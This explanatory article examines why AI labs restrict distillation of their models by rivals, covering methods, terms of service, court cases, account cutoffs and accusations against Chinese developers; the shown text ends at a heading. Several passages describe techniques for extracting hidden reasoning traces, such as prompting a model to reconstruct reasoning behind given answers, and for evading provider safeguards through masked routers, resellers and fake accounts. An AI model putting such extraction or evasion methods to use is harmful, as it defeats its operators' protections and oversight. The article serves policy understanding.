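# Why frontier AI labs restrict distillation by rivals: safety and commercial motives

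## What is distillation, and why do labs say they restrict it?

Distillation means training one AI model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Engineers have used it for more than a decade, mostly to turn a large model into a smaller one that costs less to run. It became controversial when developers began distilling their competitors' models. The leading American AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, forbid rivals from doing this, close the accounts of customers they catch doing it, and hide much of the text that would be most useful to a copier. They say these restrictions keep dangerous capabilities from spreading without safeguards. Critics say the restrictions mainly protect the companies' market position.

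A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how probable each possible next word is, given the words so far. Training adjusts those numbers. A developer first trains the model on an enormous body of general text, then on smaller amounts of chosen material, such as solved problems or good answers to questions. Engineers call this later training fine-tuning. Most copying happens at this stage, when a developer fine-tunes a working model on material that a better model has written.

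Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean of Google named distillation in a 2015 paper, in which the student model learned from the teacher model's probabilities as well as its final choices. Suppose the teacher gives one possible next word a probability of 60%, another 30% and another 10%, and outputs the most likely one. A student trained on all three probabilities learns that the second word was also a reasonable choice, while a student trained on the text sees only the chosen word. A model's owner can read these probabilities at will. The *Issue Brief* (2026) on distillation from the Frontier Model Forum, an association that the leading labs founded and fund, notes that outsiders often have only the text.

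A student can still be trained on the teacher's text alone. Fine-tuning adjusts the student's parameters to minimize the sum −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), where x is the request, y₁, y₂ and so on are the words of the teacher's reply, and p is the probability that the student gives to each word, given the request and the words before it. The correction is larger for words to which the student gives a lower probability.

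Outsiders can use most of the leading models only through an app or an API, a paid interface that lets their software send requests to the model and receive answers. The model stays on computers that the developer or its cloud partners control. A request and its reply together are called an exchange, and labs count suspected copying in exchanges. Other developers release open weights, which means they publish the model's parameters, and anyone with enough hardware can then run the model or fine-tune it further without supervision. OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss, in August 2025 and studied what a hostile user might make of it. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how its researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at biology, using web browsing and tasks related to creating biological threats, and at hacking, using puzzles in a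 coding environment. Anyone who downloaded the weights could attempt the same, though OpenAI's altered model still did worse than o3, one of the company's closed models.

Labs object only to unauthorised distillation, meaning distillation that the teacher's owner has forbidden. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) describes distillation as widely used and legitimate, and says frontier labs (the developers of the most capable models) routinely distil their own models to give customers smaller and cheaper versions. The Frontier Model Forum also counts distillation of an open model as authorised if the model's licence permits it. For unauthorised distillation, the labs prefer the harsher terms "adversarial distillation", "illicit distillation" and "distillation attack". OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026)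 defines it as the systematic and unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to help train, reproduce or improve another. The engineering is much the same with or without permission, and the Forum concedes that every method on its list of adversarial techniques also has benign uses.

### Three uses of a teacher

A developer might have a model that often fails at a small programming task, such as writing a function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list, or nothing if there isn't one. The developer might also have access to a better model.

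The simplest method is to collect the teacher's answers. The developer sends the task to the teacher, which returns a few lines of working code that remove duplicates, sort the remaining items, and return the second-to-last, or nothing if fewer than two remain. The developer saves the task and code as a pair. After doing this for many thousands of tasks, the developer fine-tunes the student to produce the teacher's code when given the same task. The Frontier Model Forum calls this synthetic data generation, and its appeal is that nobody has to write the examples by hand.

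The code alone doesn't show how the teacher arrived at it. Current models write out their steps as they work towards an answer, and this text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. For the task above, the trace might start with a plan to sort the list and take the second item from the top. The teacher might then test the plan on 5, 5, 3 and get 5, which is also the largest number, so it would have to remove duplicates first. Next, it might test a list with only one number. A student trained on the trace as well as the code gets practice at testing ideas against awkward cases, which is useful on very different tasks.

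Student models trained on full reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults to repair, while those trained on summarised traces scored 71.8%, according to a Chinese news report on Anthropic's own tests (许, 2026, *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*). Labs commonly show users only summaries of this kind, so copiers look for other ways to obtain the reasoning. Anthropic says the Chinese developer DeepSeek gave Claude finished answers and asked it to imagine and write out the reasoning behind them. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a copier can also give the teacher model a draft trace and ask for criticism and improvements.

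When the teacher gives grades, it doesn't need to write a solution. Suppose the student makes four attempts at the function, and the teacher marks each out of ten on whether it handles duplicates, handles short lists and is readable. If the marks are 10, 10, 4 and 0, the average is 6. Training then makes attempts like the two that scored above average more likely, and attempts like the other two less likely. This is reinforcement learning. The marks are the reward signal, and a model that supplies them is a reward model. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek also used Claude in this way.

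The developer hardly needs a teacher's grades for this task, since it can run the code on a few lists and see whether it works. Grades are more useful where no such test exists, such as judging whether an explanation is clear or a software design is sensible. The Frontier Model Forum describes two refinements of this method. A copier can ask the grader to explain its criteria and how it weighs them, which again produces reasoning text. It can also train another model to distinguish the teacher's replies from the student's, and reward the student when that model can't tell them apart.

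### Safeguards inside the model and around it

Someone who asks a commercial model for help with a cyberattack may run into two kinds of protection. Trained-in safeguards are habits of refusal and caution that the model learned in training and that are stored in its parameters. Provider-side safeguards are what the company runs around the model: filters that block some requests and replies, monitoring for suspicious patterns across accounts, and bans. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists the alignment of the model separately from blocking safeguards and monitoring. Neither kind is fully reliable. The policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told the US Senate's judiciary committee in April that the leading American companies work against misuse at several layers "with mixed success", and that they have to weigh prevention against easy access to their products.

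A copy can inherit only the safeguards trained into the original model, and perhaps not all of those. The student learns from the teacher's text, so it may learn to decline dangerous requests if the copier's collection includes the teacher's refusals. If the collection consists of simple coding answers, such as list functions, the student has few refusals to learn from. Filters and account monitoring by staff are not part of the text, so whoever runs the student has to rebuild them. After an open-weight release, there is no single operator to do that.

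That last loss doesn't depend on copying, since a company that developed an equally capable model itself and then published the weights would leave it just as far outside anyone's supervision. Anthropic's statement that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to retain its safeguards is therefore close to a truism for filters and monitoring, but for refusals it is an empirical claim that could turn out to be true or false.

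### The reasons the labs give

Nevertheless, the labs' published case centres on this loss of safeguards. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that copying lets dangerous capabilities spread without many of their protections, and named bioweapons and cyberattacks as dangers. The Frontier Model Forum also argued, in its brief published the same day, that malicious actors can replicate a model's core capabilities without its safety measures.

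By October Anthropic had changed the wording. The first concern in its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) is that distillation lets companies build models near the frontier, which they have in practice released without proportionally robust safeguards. Anthropic's example is Zhipu, a Chinese developer it accuses of distilling the cyber capabilities of leading American models. In February Anthropic had predicted what copying does to a model's safeguards, but the October claim is about what companies have done with their models, and it could be true even if the fault lay entirely in how they released them. That makes the claim easier to defend, but it also ties the danger less closely to distillation.

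OpenAI published its fullest statement, *Combatting adversarial distillation*, on 20 November. Its first heading is "Why distillation is a safety issue", and another concerns the importance of exact reasoning traces for cyber safety. The blogger O'Shei (2026), who thinks users should see the traces they pay for, writes in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that the company's justification is the transfer of capability in dual-use areas such as offensive security, where the same skills serve both defence and attack.

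Dual use also explains why copying something as harmless as coding help could be dangerous, even if the copier never asks about weapons. The Frontier Model Forum lists the capabilities that copiers usually target and describes a concern about each. Skill at solving mathematical and scientific problems may carry over to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear matters. Skill at writing, debugging and running code over long stretches may carry over to cyberattacks, and the Forum holds that a student model distilled for coding will have learned little, if any, of its teacher's safety training. Models that interpret diagrams could help reconstruct sensitive procedures, and general reasoning helps with all kinds of planning. The Forum's brief surveys methods and risks but includes no experiments that measure any of these effects.

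The three campaigns that Anthropic described in February targeted agentic reasoning (planning and carrying out long tasks), the use of software tools, and coding. These capabilities could plausibly help someone carry out a cyberattack. Businesses also pay for them, and Anthropic calls them Claude's "most differentiated capabilities", which is how a company compares its product with others. The copiers' choice of targets is therefore poor evidence of whether the labs worry more about safety or about losing business.

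Anthropic also warns that foreign labs can feed copied capabilities into military, intelligence and surveillance systems, and that authoritarian governments could then use them for offensive cyber operations, disinformation and mass surveillance. If the copier publishes the weights, the capabilities spread beyond any government's control. This argument is separate from the one about safeguards, because a foreign army's model would worry the US government nearly as much even if it had an excellent filter against bioweapon requests.

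The other reason is export controls, the American restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. Anthropic supports these controls and says that distillation undermines them by letting Chinese labs close the gap the controls are meant to preserve. Observers, it says, then mistake the labs' quick progress for proof that the controls do not work. Anthropic adds that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips, which strengthens the case for restricting them. The Frontier Model Forum likewise says that a student model's capabilities depend partly on how many outputs the copier obtains and partly on the copier's computing power. But this argument for restricting distillation is about keeping a lead, and an American lab's own lead is hard to separate from its country's.

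Commercial competition was more prominent in the earlier complaints. The labs' terms of service, which long predate these posts, refer to competing models and products. When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, OpenAI accused it of taking reasoning traces through the API. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert describes this as an accusation of stealing in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent American lawmakers a memo on the subject. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) highlighted the memo's charge that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on the capabilities of OpenAI and other frontier labs, which is a complaint about who pays for those capabilities.

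Over the following months, the emphasis shifted toward national security and safety. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) notes that Anthropic released a policy paper in May, during President Trump's trip to China, that highlighted distillation as a key challenge in the competition between the two countries. By July, both companies were telling the US government that distillation threatened national security, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026). In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) listed distillation among seven areas of harm, alongside cyber operations, surveillance and biological misuse. OpenAI's heading about a "safety issue" followed in November.

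This shift is easy to overstate. Anthropic led with safeguards as early as February, and in October it still said that copiers get frontier capabilities for a fraction of the time and cost, so the newer reasons were added to the older one. The documents also had different readers. The change in emphasis has at least two possible causes. Models became much better at hacking during 2026, which would make an honest lab worry more about copies. Governments are also more likely to act on a security threat than on a company's lost sales, so a lab that wanted their help would have learned to emphasize security.

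### The argument in four premises

Stripped of its setting, the safety argument for the restrictions depends on four premises:

1. Copying passes on dangerous capability. The student gains abilities that could do serious harm, and does not merely pick up the teacher's style.
2. The developer releases the copy without comparable safeguards, trained-in or provider-side.
3. The rival would not soon have reached that capability otherwise, whether through its own research or by learning from models that it may freely use.
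4. The restrictions reduce copying enough to matter.

The labs say most about the first two. On the third, Anthropic asserts that the rapid advances of Chinese labs depend "in significant part" on what they extract from American models, whereas Sokhansanj thinks policymakers should find out how much distillation contributes before they add restrictions. Many of these developers build capabilities some months after the leading labs have shown them, but they may do so without copying anyone. On the fourth, Anthropic estimates that new defences have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99 percent.

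All four are matters of degree, and weakness in any one weakens the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that copying gives a rival a dangerous capability six months early, and that the restrictions cut this to three months. The three-month delay prevents little misuse if the rival guards its model about as well as the original lab does. But if the rival publishes the weights of a model that will help anyone attack a power grid, the delay gives defenders time to repair their systems, which might matter a great deal.

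The commercial explanation is that copying lets rivals sell cheap substitutes for models that cost the labs a great deal to develop, and the restrictions delay those substitutes. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) describes Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as one of several Chinese open models that offer good-enough performance free or at low cost.

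The safety and commercial explanations can both be true. A lab that bans an account used for distillation may slow the spread of hacking skills and also keep its customers. But if a rival, such as another American company, guards its models as carefully as the lab does, the lab has little safety reason to stop it from distilling and still has a strong commercial reason.

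## What do the labs' terms forbid, and whom have they cut off?

Customers accept the ban on distillation as part of the contract when they open an account. The terms of use that OpenAI (2023) issued on 14 March, the day it released GPT-4, forbade customers to "use output from the Services to develop models that compete with OpenAI". The rule depended on whether a model competed with OpenAI, not on whether it was safe. It applied to a customer who sold a well-guarded chatbot trained on GPT-4's answers, but not to one who trained a reckless model that didn't compete with OpenAI, though other rules might have forbidden that.

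By November, OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) included two exceptions. Customers could use outputs to fine-tune OpenAI's own models. They could also use outputs to train models that sort or label data, such as spam filters, provided they did not distribute or sell those models. OpenAI kept both exceptions in its services agreement of May 2025. Keeping a filter private does limit the spread of what it has learned, but the condition is hard to read as a safety measure, because a spam filter is about the least dangerous thing anyone could distil from GPT-4.

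Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* are broader than OpenAI's clause, which concerned outputs used to develop a model. Unless Anthropic expressly approves, a customer may not use Claude to "build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models", or help anyone else do so. This also covers a rival's engineer who asks Claude to write the payment page for a competing chatbot, although no model is trained on the code. An archived version of Anthropic's consumer terms is as broad, barring users from developing "any products or services that compete with our Services".

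Google's clause is narrower, but it too depends only on whether the new model competes. Customers may not use the Gemini API to "develop models that compete with the Services". Google's examples of these services are the API itself and AI Studio.

Meta imposed such a ban even though it could not monitor how people used its model. It published the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023 under a licence that forbade using the model or its outputs to improve any other large language model. A year later, with Llama 3.1, Meta dropped the ban and asked only that developers who used Llama to improve another model put "Llama" at the start of that model's name. DeepSeek went further and released R1 under a licence that lets anyone distil it.

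Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in the version in force since 12 November, forbids customers to train any AI model on Claude's outputs without Anthropic's permission, whether or not they compete with Anthropic. Read literally, this stops a museum from using those outputs to train a small model to sort its own catalogue unless Anthropic permits it. Anthropic describes the policy as a way to prevent real-world harm, but it lists this rule under abuse of its platform, alongside using stolen payment cards and opening a new account to evade a ban. The rule includes no criteria for granting permission, such as a standard of protection that the new model must meet.

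### OpenAI's rules of 20 November 2026

OpenAI rewrote its ban in October 2026 and gave customers a month's notice. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) now justify the ban on safety grounds, stating that capable models need safeguards in proportion to their risks and that training another model on OpenAI's outputs can transfer capabilities without the safeguards. But the ban applies to models "intended as alternatives to or substitutes for OpenAI models or services". Economists define competing products similarly, as goods that buyers treat as substitutes.

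The paper OpenAI published on the day the rules took effect describes a narrower target than the rules do. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, the company objects to developers who use its outputs without permission to build a model of similar ability and then release it without equivalent safeguards. The rule forbids using the outputs to build such a model, whatever its safeguards, so a developer who trained a substitute on GPT-6.2 would be in breach even if its filters were better than OpenAI's.

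The new text also clarifies what counts as using a model for training. Suppose a rival wants to train a coding model on problems like the list function in the previous section. The rival breaks the rule if it asks GPT-6.2 to invent the problems, even if its own staff write every solution. It also breaks the rule if it asks GPT-6.2 for a marking scheme or for marks, or has GPT-6.2 pick the best thousand of ten thousand attempts by the rival's own model, even though nothing GPT-6.2 wrote would then enter the training data. OpenAI's earlier clause about using output "to develop" competing models arguably covered all of this, but a customer could have disputed it.

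A data company that prepares such material for someone else also breaches the terms, even if it never trains a model itself. Customers may still use OpenAI's models for research, software development, evaluation and benchmarking, but the ban applies if they later put the outputs of an evaluation into a competitor's training data.

A separate rule forbids attempts to extract "protected reasoning" by unauthorised access, reverse engineering or getting round safeguards. It applies whatever the user's motive or intended use, so someone who tricks the model out of curiosity breaks the rule just as a competitor would. It also doesn't depend on how good anyone's safeguards are.

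Whether a company may resell access does depend on its safeguards. Companies that connect their own customers directly to OpenAI's models now need OpenAI's review and approval. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) gives the examples of model routers and AI gateways, services that pass each request to one of several models. Approved companies must apply protections that meet OpenAI's standards and investigate suspected misuse. An app that only uses a model for its own features does not need approval for doing so. The rule gives OpenAI clear grounds to close the accounts of transfer stations, the Chinese grey-market resellers that pass on requests to American models and hide where those requests come from. Anthropic also forbids unauthorised resale. But the required safeguards are the intermediary's, and a model that someone trains on the outputs can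 still have none.

OpenAI may grant particular partners exceptions to its policies, and it lists "applicable safeguards" among the factors it considers, so a rival with strong safeguards could in principle ask for an exception. But the rival would have no right to one, and the only example OpenAI gives concerns national security and police work.

### Anthropic's test of ownership

Anthropic's regional policy restricts access to Claude for people and companies with certain ties to unsupported countries, such as Russia and China. The clarified version took effect with the new usage rules on 12 November. According to Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026), people may not use Claude while they are in one of these countries. Companies registered there may not use it either, nor may their employees abroad. The policy also excludes companies anywhere in the world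 if people or organisations from those countries hold a controlling stake. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) describes the test as majority ownership or control, so a company would also be excluded if a minority owner from one of those countries ran it.

A Chinese-owned shoe factory in Vietnam therefore cannot use Claude to answer customers' emails, even though it does not compete with Anthropic. A French AI developer can open an account even if it competes directly with Anthropic, but it must then follow the commercial terms. Anthropic excludes Chinese developers regardless of how good their safeguards are.

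Russian news outlets reported this in November as a new ban. Meduza compared the lists of supported countries from May and November and found them identical. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of that month's changes as clarifications of existing rules. The ownership test dates from September 2025. OpenAI's 2025 services agreement also limited customers to supported countries, but this applied to their location, and there was no general bar on who owned them.

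### Can the labs enforce the clauses in court?

Peter Henderson, a computer scientist and lawyer at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, reported in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (December 2024) that companies had suspended accounts, but that no model developer had sued for damages or an injunction to enforce such terms. They thought developers had good reason not to sue, because the terms might not hold up in court.

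A lab's obvious claim against a customer who breaks its terms is breach of contract. To bring it, the lab has to know who the customer was, and people whom the terms exclude tend to register under other names. The contract also binds only those who accepted it. A developer in Beijing who buys users' saved exchanges from a reseller, for example, has not agreed to OpenAI's or Anthropic's terms.

Even a lab that wins in court might not recover much. Anthropic's commercial terms exclude claims for lost profits and limit each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months. If a copier spent $200,000 on Claude and then took $50 million of business from Anthropic, the contract would allow at most $200,000. In April 2025 the California Supreme Court held, in New England Country Foods v. VanLaw, that companies can use such caps to limit liability for a pure breach of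 contract but not for deliberate injury. To recover more, Anthropic would therefore need to prove something worse than a breach, such as fraud. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement protects it better, because OpenAI can claim lost profits from a customer who breaks the restrictions on use, and the twelve-month cap does not apply if the breach was wilful.

Both companies also reserve the right to seek an injunction, a court order to stop. They send most other disputes to private arbitration, which produces few public rulings, so the clauses could stay untested for years even if the labs were enforcing them. Arbitration has an advantage over court against a foreign copier in a country such as China, which has joined the New York Convention, under which countries enforce each other's arbitral awards. No comparable treaty covers American court judgments there.

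Federal copyright law is a further obstacle because it overrides state-law claims that amount to copyright under another name, a doctrine called preemption. In 2022 a federal appeals court in New York threw out a claim by the lyrics website Genius, which accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of the site's terms. Genius did not own the copyright in the songs, and the court would not let it obtain much the same control by contract. In May 2024 a federal judge in California rejected similar claims by X, formerly Twitter, against Bright Data, a company that collects public web pages and sells the data. Henderson and Lemley think this trend could undermine the labs' contract claims too.

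Other courts have been more willing to enforce contracts. In ProCD v. Zeidenberg (1996), a federal appeals court in Chicago enforced a software licence over a telephone directory that copyright did not protect, reasoning that a contract, unlike copyright, binds only the people who agree to it. In 2022 a California court found that hiQ, a data company, had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping profiles and using fake ones. The labs have a stronger case than X had, since nobody can use a paid API without opening an account and accepting the terms. The outcome might depend on which court hears the case.

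Copyright is a poor basis for a claim, because American law protects only works with a human author and nobody at OpenAI writes GPT-6.2's answers. A federal appeals court in Washington confirmed the human-author rule in March 2025, in Thaler v. Perlmutter, when it refused to let a computer scientist register a picture that he said his machine had made alone. Even if OpenAI did have a copyright in the answers, its agreement would give that copyright to the customer, since OpenAI assigns all its rights in outputs, "if any". Anthropic assigns its rights only to customers who obey its terms, so it could argue that a copier never received them, but it probably had no rights to assign.

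Copyright law treats human writing differently. In February 2025 a federal judge in Delaware ruled that the start-up Ross Intelligence had infringed copyright when it trained a legal search tool on short case summaries written by editors at Thomson Reuters, a rival, for its Westlaw database. Ross appealed, but even if Thomson Reuters wins, the ruling would be little help to a company whose text comes from a machine.

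Trade secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Ordinary outputs hardly qualify, because the lab sells them to customers, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts treat them as the customer's confidential information. Federal law also permits reverse engineering. A lab could reply that a copier who uses fake accounts relies on misrepresentation, which the statute lists among improper means. It could also cite Compulife v. Newman (2020), in which a federal appeals court held that using a bot to take millions of insurance quotes from a public website could be misappropriation of the underlying database, even though anyone could look up a single quote. A trade secret claim looks stronger for hidden reasoning traces than for answers, since the labs do not give customers the full traces.

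### The antitrust objection

Another objection to the labs' clauses is that they restrain competition. California law governs most American customers' contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic, and it is unusually hostile to agreements that keep people out of a trade. But the California Supreme Court held in Ixchel v. Biogen (2020) that such a restraint between businesses is not automatically void, and that courts must ask whether it harms competition more than it helps. The answer would then depend largely on market power. A developer whom Anthropic turns away can still learn from DeepSeek's open models, which would help Anthropic's defense. When OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all impose similar bans, however, the developer cannot avoid them by switching between the three.

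Safety would be an awkward defence in such a case. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered a professional rule that stopped engineers from bidding against each other on price. The engineers' society said that price competition would lead to careless work and endanger the public, but the court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. The labs' safety argument is similar, although the engineers' rule was an agreement among competitors, which courts treat more severely than one company's contract with its customers. American courts do often accept that a restraint can prevent free-riding, where one company benefits from another's investment without paying for it. A lab's lawyers might therefore do better to argue from commercial interest than from the risk of bioweapons.

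Henderson and Lemley expect the clauses against competing models to fare worse in court than clauses against harmful uses. They would rather have legislators decide which uses of AI to forbid, because private bans can discourage honest research and give companies something like a copyright that the law never granted. They admit that this would leave developers with fewer ways to stop harmful use.

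People who worry about breaking rules are the most likely to obey a doubtful clause. In March 2023, Stanford researchers trained Alpaca, a small instruction-following model, on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. They limited it to academic research, citing OpenAI's ban on developing competing models as one reason. A company that buys accounts through resellers under false names is unlikely to be so careful.

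Labs can stop serving a customer without going to court. American law generally lets a company choose its customers, as the Supreme Court affirmed in Verizon v. Trinko (2004), with narrow exceptions for monopolists. A lab can close an account without proving its losses or showing that anyone owns a copyright, and the customer then has to decide whether to sue.

### Four cutoffs

OpenAI suspended the account of ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, in December 2023. Alex Heath of The Verge had reported from internal documents that ByteDance relied on OpenAI's API at nearly every stage of developing its own language model, under the name Project Seed, including for training and evaluation. Employees had discussed how to disguise the evidence. OpenAI's spokesman said that customers must follow its usage policies so that its technology is used for good. He described ByteDance's use as minimal and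 said the account would stay suspended during an investigation.

ByteDance replied that it had a licence from Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models. But a licence to use the API in products does not permit training a competitor, and OpenAI's business terms of the previous month had forbidden it. ByteDance acknowledged that GPT-generated data had helped to annotate its model early in the project, but said it had removed that data from its training set around the middle of 2023. The dispute was at least partly about distillation, but OpenAI did not publicly describe any dangerous ability that ByteDance might have gained.

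Anthropic's cutoff of Windsurf in June 2025 had little to do with distillation. Windsurf made a code editor that let programmers use AI models, including Claude, and press reports said that OpenAI had agreed to buy it for about $3 billion. On 3 June, Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, announced that Anthropic had given less than five days' notice before withdrawing nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to several Claude models. He said Windsurf had wanted to pay for the full capacity, and that he was disappointed by the decision and the short notice.

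Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said two days later that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He added that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to reserve it for customers who would stay with it. These are ordinary business reasons, and Kaplan presented them that way. OpenAI's purchase then fell through, and another start-up, Cognition, bought what remained of Windsurf in July. Cognition announced at the same time that Windsurf's users again had full access to the latest Claude models. Access returned once OpenAI no longer seemed likely to own the editor, although the editor had not become any safer in those six weeks.

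Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude at the end of July 2025, Kylie Robison of Wired reported on 1 August. Her sources said that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools through the API and compared it with OpenAI's models at coding and creative writing. Staff also checked how Claude responded to prompts about child sexual abuse, self-harm and defamation, which let OpenAI see how its own models behaved in the same conditions and adjust them.

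Anthropic's spokesman, Christopher Nulty, said OpenAI's technical staff had been using Anthropic's coding tools ahead of the launch of GPT-5, which he called "a direct violation of our terms of service". Wired pointed to clauses in Anthropic's commercial terms that forbid customers from building a competing product, training competing models, or reverse engineering or duplicating the service. Nulty's description fits the ban on building a competing product, but his published remarks did not accuse OpenAI of training GPT-5 on Claude's outputs.

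OpenAI answered that evaluating other companies' systems is standard in the industry, to measure progress and improve safety. Hannah Wong, its head of communications, said OpenAI respected the decision but found it disappointing, since Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. The two companies were partly talking about different activities, because testing a model is different from using it to write software. Nulty said Anthropic would continue to give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. When Wired asked how the cutoff would affect that work, Anthropic did not clarify.

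Five weeks later Anthropic barred companies under Chinese control wherever they operated. It had already closed Claude to customers in China, but *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) said that Chinese companies were getting access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. The new rule covered any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported regions. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. It also warned that they could use its models to advance their own AI through distillation and compete with "trusted technology companies headquartered in the United States and allied countries". Anthropic therefore openly gave competition as a reason, though it described this as competition between countries' industries. It did not mention the safeguards on the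 models these companies might build.

The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* named ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba as companies the rule could affect. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer quoted by TRT World, called it the first formal public ban of this kind by a major American AI company. An Anthropic executive put the lost revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). Anthropic's annualized revenue was then about $5 billion, so a loss of $250 million, for example, would have been about 5% of it. Accepting such a large loss counts against the idea that Anthropic was simply after more revenue, although some of the customers it gave up were also competitors.

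Zhipu, which Anthropic would later accuse of copying, responded by inviting Claude's users to switch to its own models, with free use to start. Yao Shunyu, a researcher who left Anthropic for Google DeepMind that autumn, wrote that he strongly disagreed with Anthropic's statements calling China an adversarial nation, and that they made up about 40% of his reasons for leaving.

### An American lab with safeguards of its own

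Fear of copies without safeguards explains Anthropic's withdrawal of Claude from OpenAI less well than it explains the other three cutoffs. OpenAI is an American company, so the arguments about Chinese intelligence services and export controls do not apply to it. It did not publish the weights of its leading models. When it released GPT-5 on 7 August, it treated the version that reasons at length as highly capable in biology and added extra safeguards as a precaution.

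Anthropic also had unusually good evidence about OpenAI's trained-in safeguards, because the two companies had tested each other's models early that summer with some of the external protections switched off. They published the results on 27 August. Anthropic's researchers found that o3, OpenAI's specialised reasoning model, behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models overall. They were more worried by GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which cooperated more readily with people who wanted to misuse them. But Anthropic did not cite these findings as grounds for the cutoff, and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, told TechCrunch that the cutoff was unrelated to the joint tests.

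Anthropic could reasonably defend applying the clause anyway. A lab that sold to every rival whose safeguards it approved of would have to inspect them all, and its competitors would accuse it of favouritism. A rule that treats all rivals alike is easier to run. Someone who fears a race between labs might also want to slow OpenAI down, however careful it is. But Anthropic's spokesman publicly complained that a competitor's engineers were using Anthropic's coding tools before a product launch, and made neither of these arguments.

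OpenAI's current rules would treat a similar case differently. They permit customers to use its models for software development and benchmarking, so Anthropic's engineers could apparently write code with GPT-6.2 as long as they kept its outputs out of Claude's training. Whether they could run safety tests is less clear, because the same policies forbid "unsolicited safety testing". When Anthropic cut off OpenAI, by its own account, it stopped OpenAI from using Claude to write code but promised to let it keep access for safety tests.

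## What is the evidence that Chinese developers copied American models?

Most of the evidence comes from the American labs that say Chinese developers copied their models. This evidence makes it very likely that several Chinese companies used American models on a huge scale and against the owners' rules. The evidence is much weaker on which Chinese models were trained on the American models' replies.

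To prove unauthorised distillation, a lab has to show that a particular company was behind the requests, kept the replies, and trained a model on them. The lab has records of the requests, the accounts and the payments. But the training happens on the other company's computers, so the lab usually has to infer the training from what the requests looked like. Labs keep most of their records private, so outsiders can see even less. They can examine the finished models and check the public claims against each other.

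### OpenAI's accusations against DeepSeek

The first suspicions came from the models' own replies. DeepSeek released V3, the general-purpose model on which it built R1, on 26 December 2024. Users soon found that V3 often identified itself as ChatGPT, and in one small test it did so five times out of eight. Training on OpenAI's outputs could cause this, but so could training on text from the web, where people had posted many conversations with ChatGPT.

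DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. Nine days later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had seen some evidence of distillation that it suspected was by DeepSeek, but would not give details. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft's security researchers had noticed people they believed were linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in the autumn of 2024. OpenAI and Microsoft opened an investigation. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but neither he nor the companies published it.

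Outsiders looked for signs of copying in R1's writing style. In March 2025 Copyleaks, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported that its classifiers attributed about 74% of R1's texts to OpenAI's models. After DeepSeek updated R1 that May, some developers said the new version had learned from Google's Gemini, as FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) recounts. One of them, Sam Paech, pointed to words and phrases that both models tended to use. Anyone can repeat such tests, which is their main advantage over the labs' claims. But a shared style doesn't show whether R1 picked it up from text collected through an API or from public web pages.

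OpenAI gave more detail in its memo of 12 February 2026 to the House of Representatives' select committee on China. According to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times, an internal review suggested that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had accessed OpenAI's models through third-party routers that hid the requests' origin. OpenAI also said it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of evading its defences, and pointed to networks of unauthorised resellers.

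The masked routes are the strongest part of OpenAI's evidence, since a customer with permission has little reason to hide. OpenAI also says that DeepSeek employees wrote code to obtain outputs in "programmatic ways", but this proves little by itself because APIs are made for that purpose. Bloomberg's report doesn't give the number of exchanges or accounts, and OpenAI's wording ("suggests", "associated with") leaves some doubt about who the users were. Just Security treats the memo as corroboration of the similar accusations that Anthropic published eleven days later. The case is stronger because two competitors describe the same behaviour, but both also want the US government to act against it.

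### Anthropic's counts

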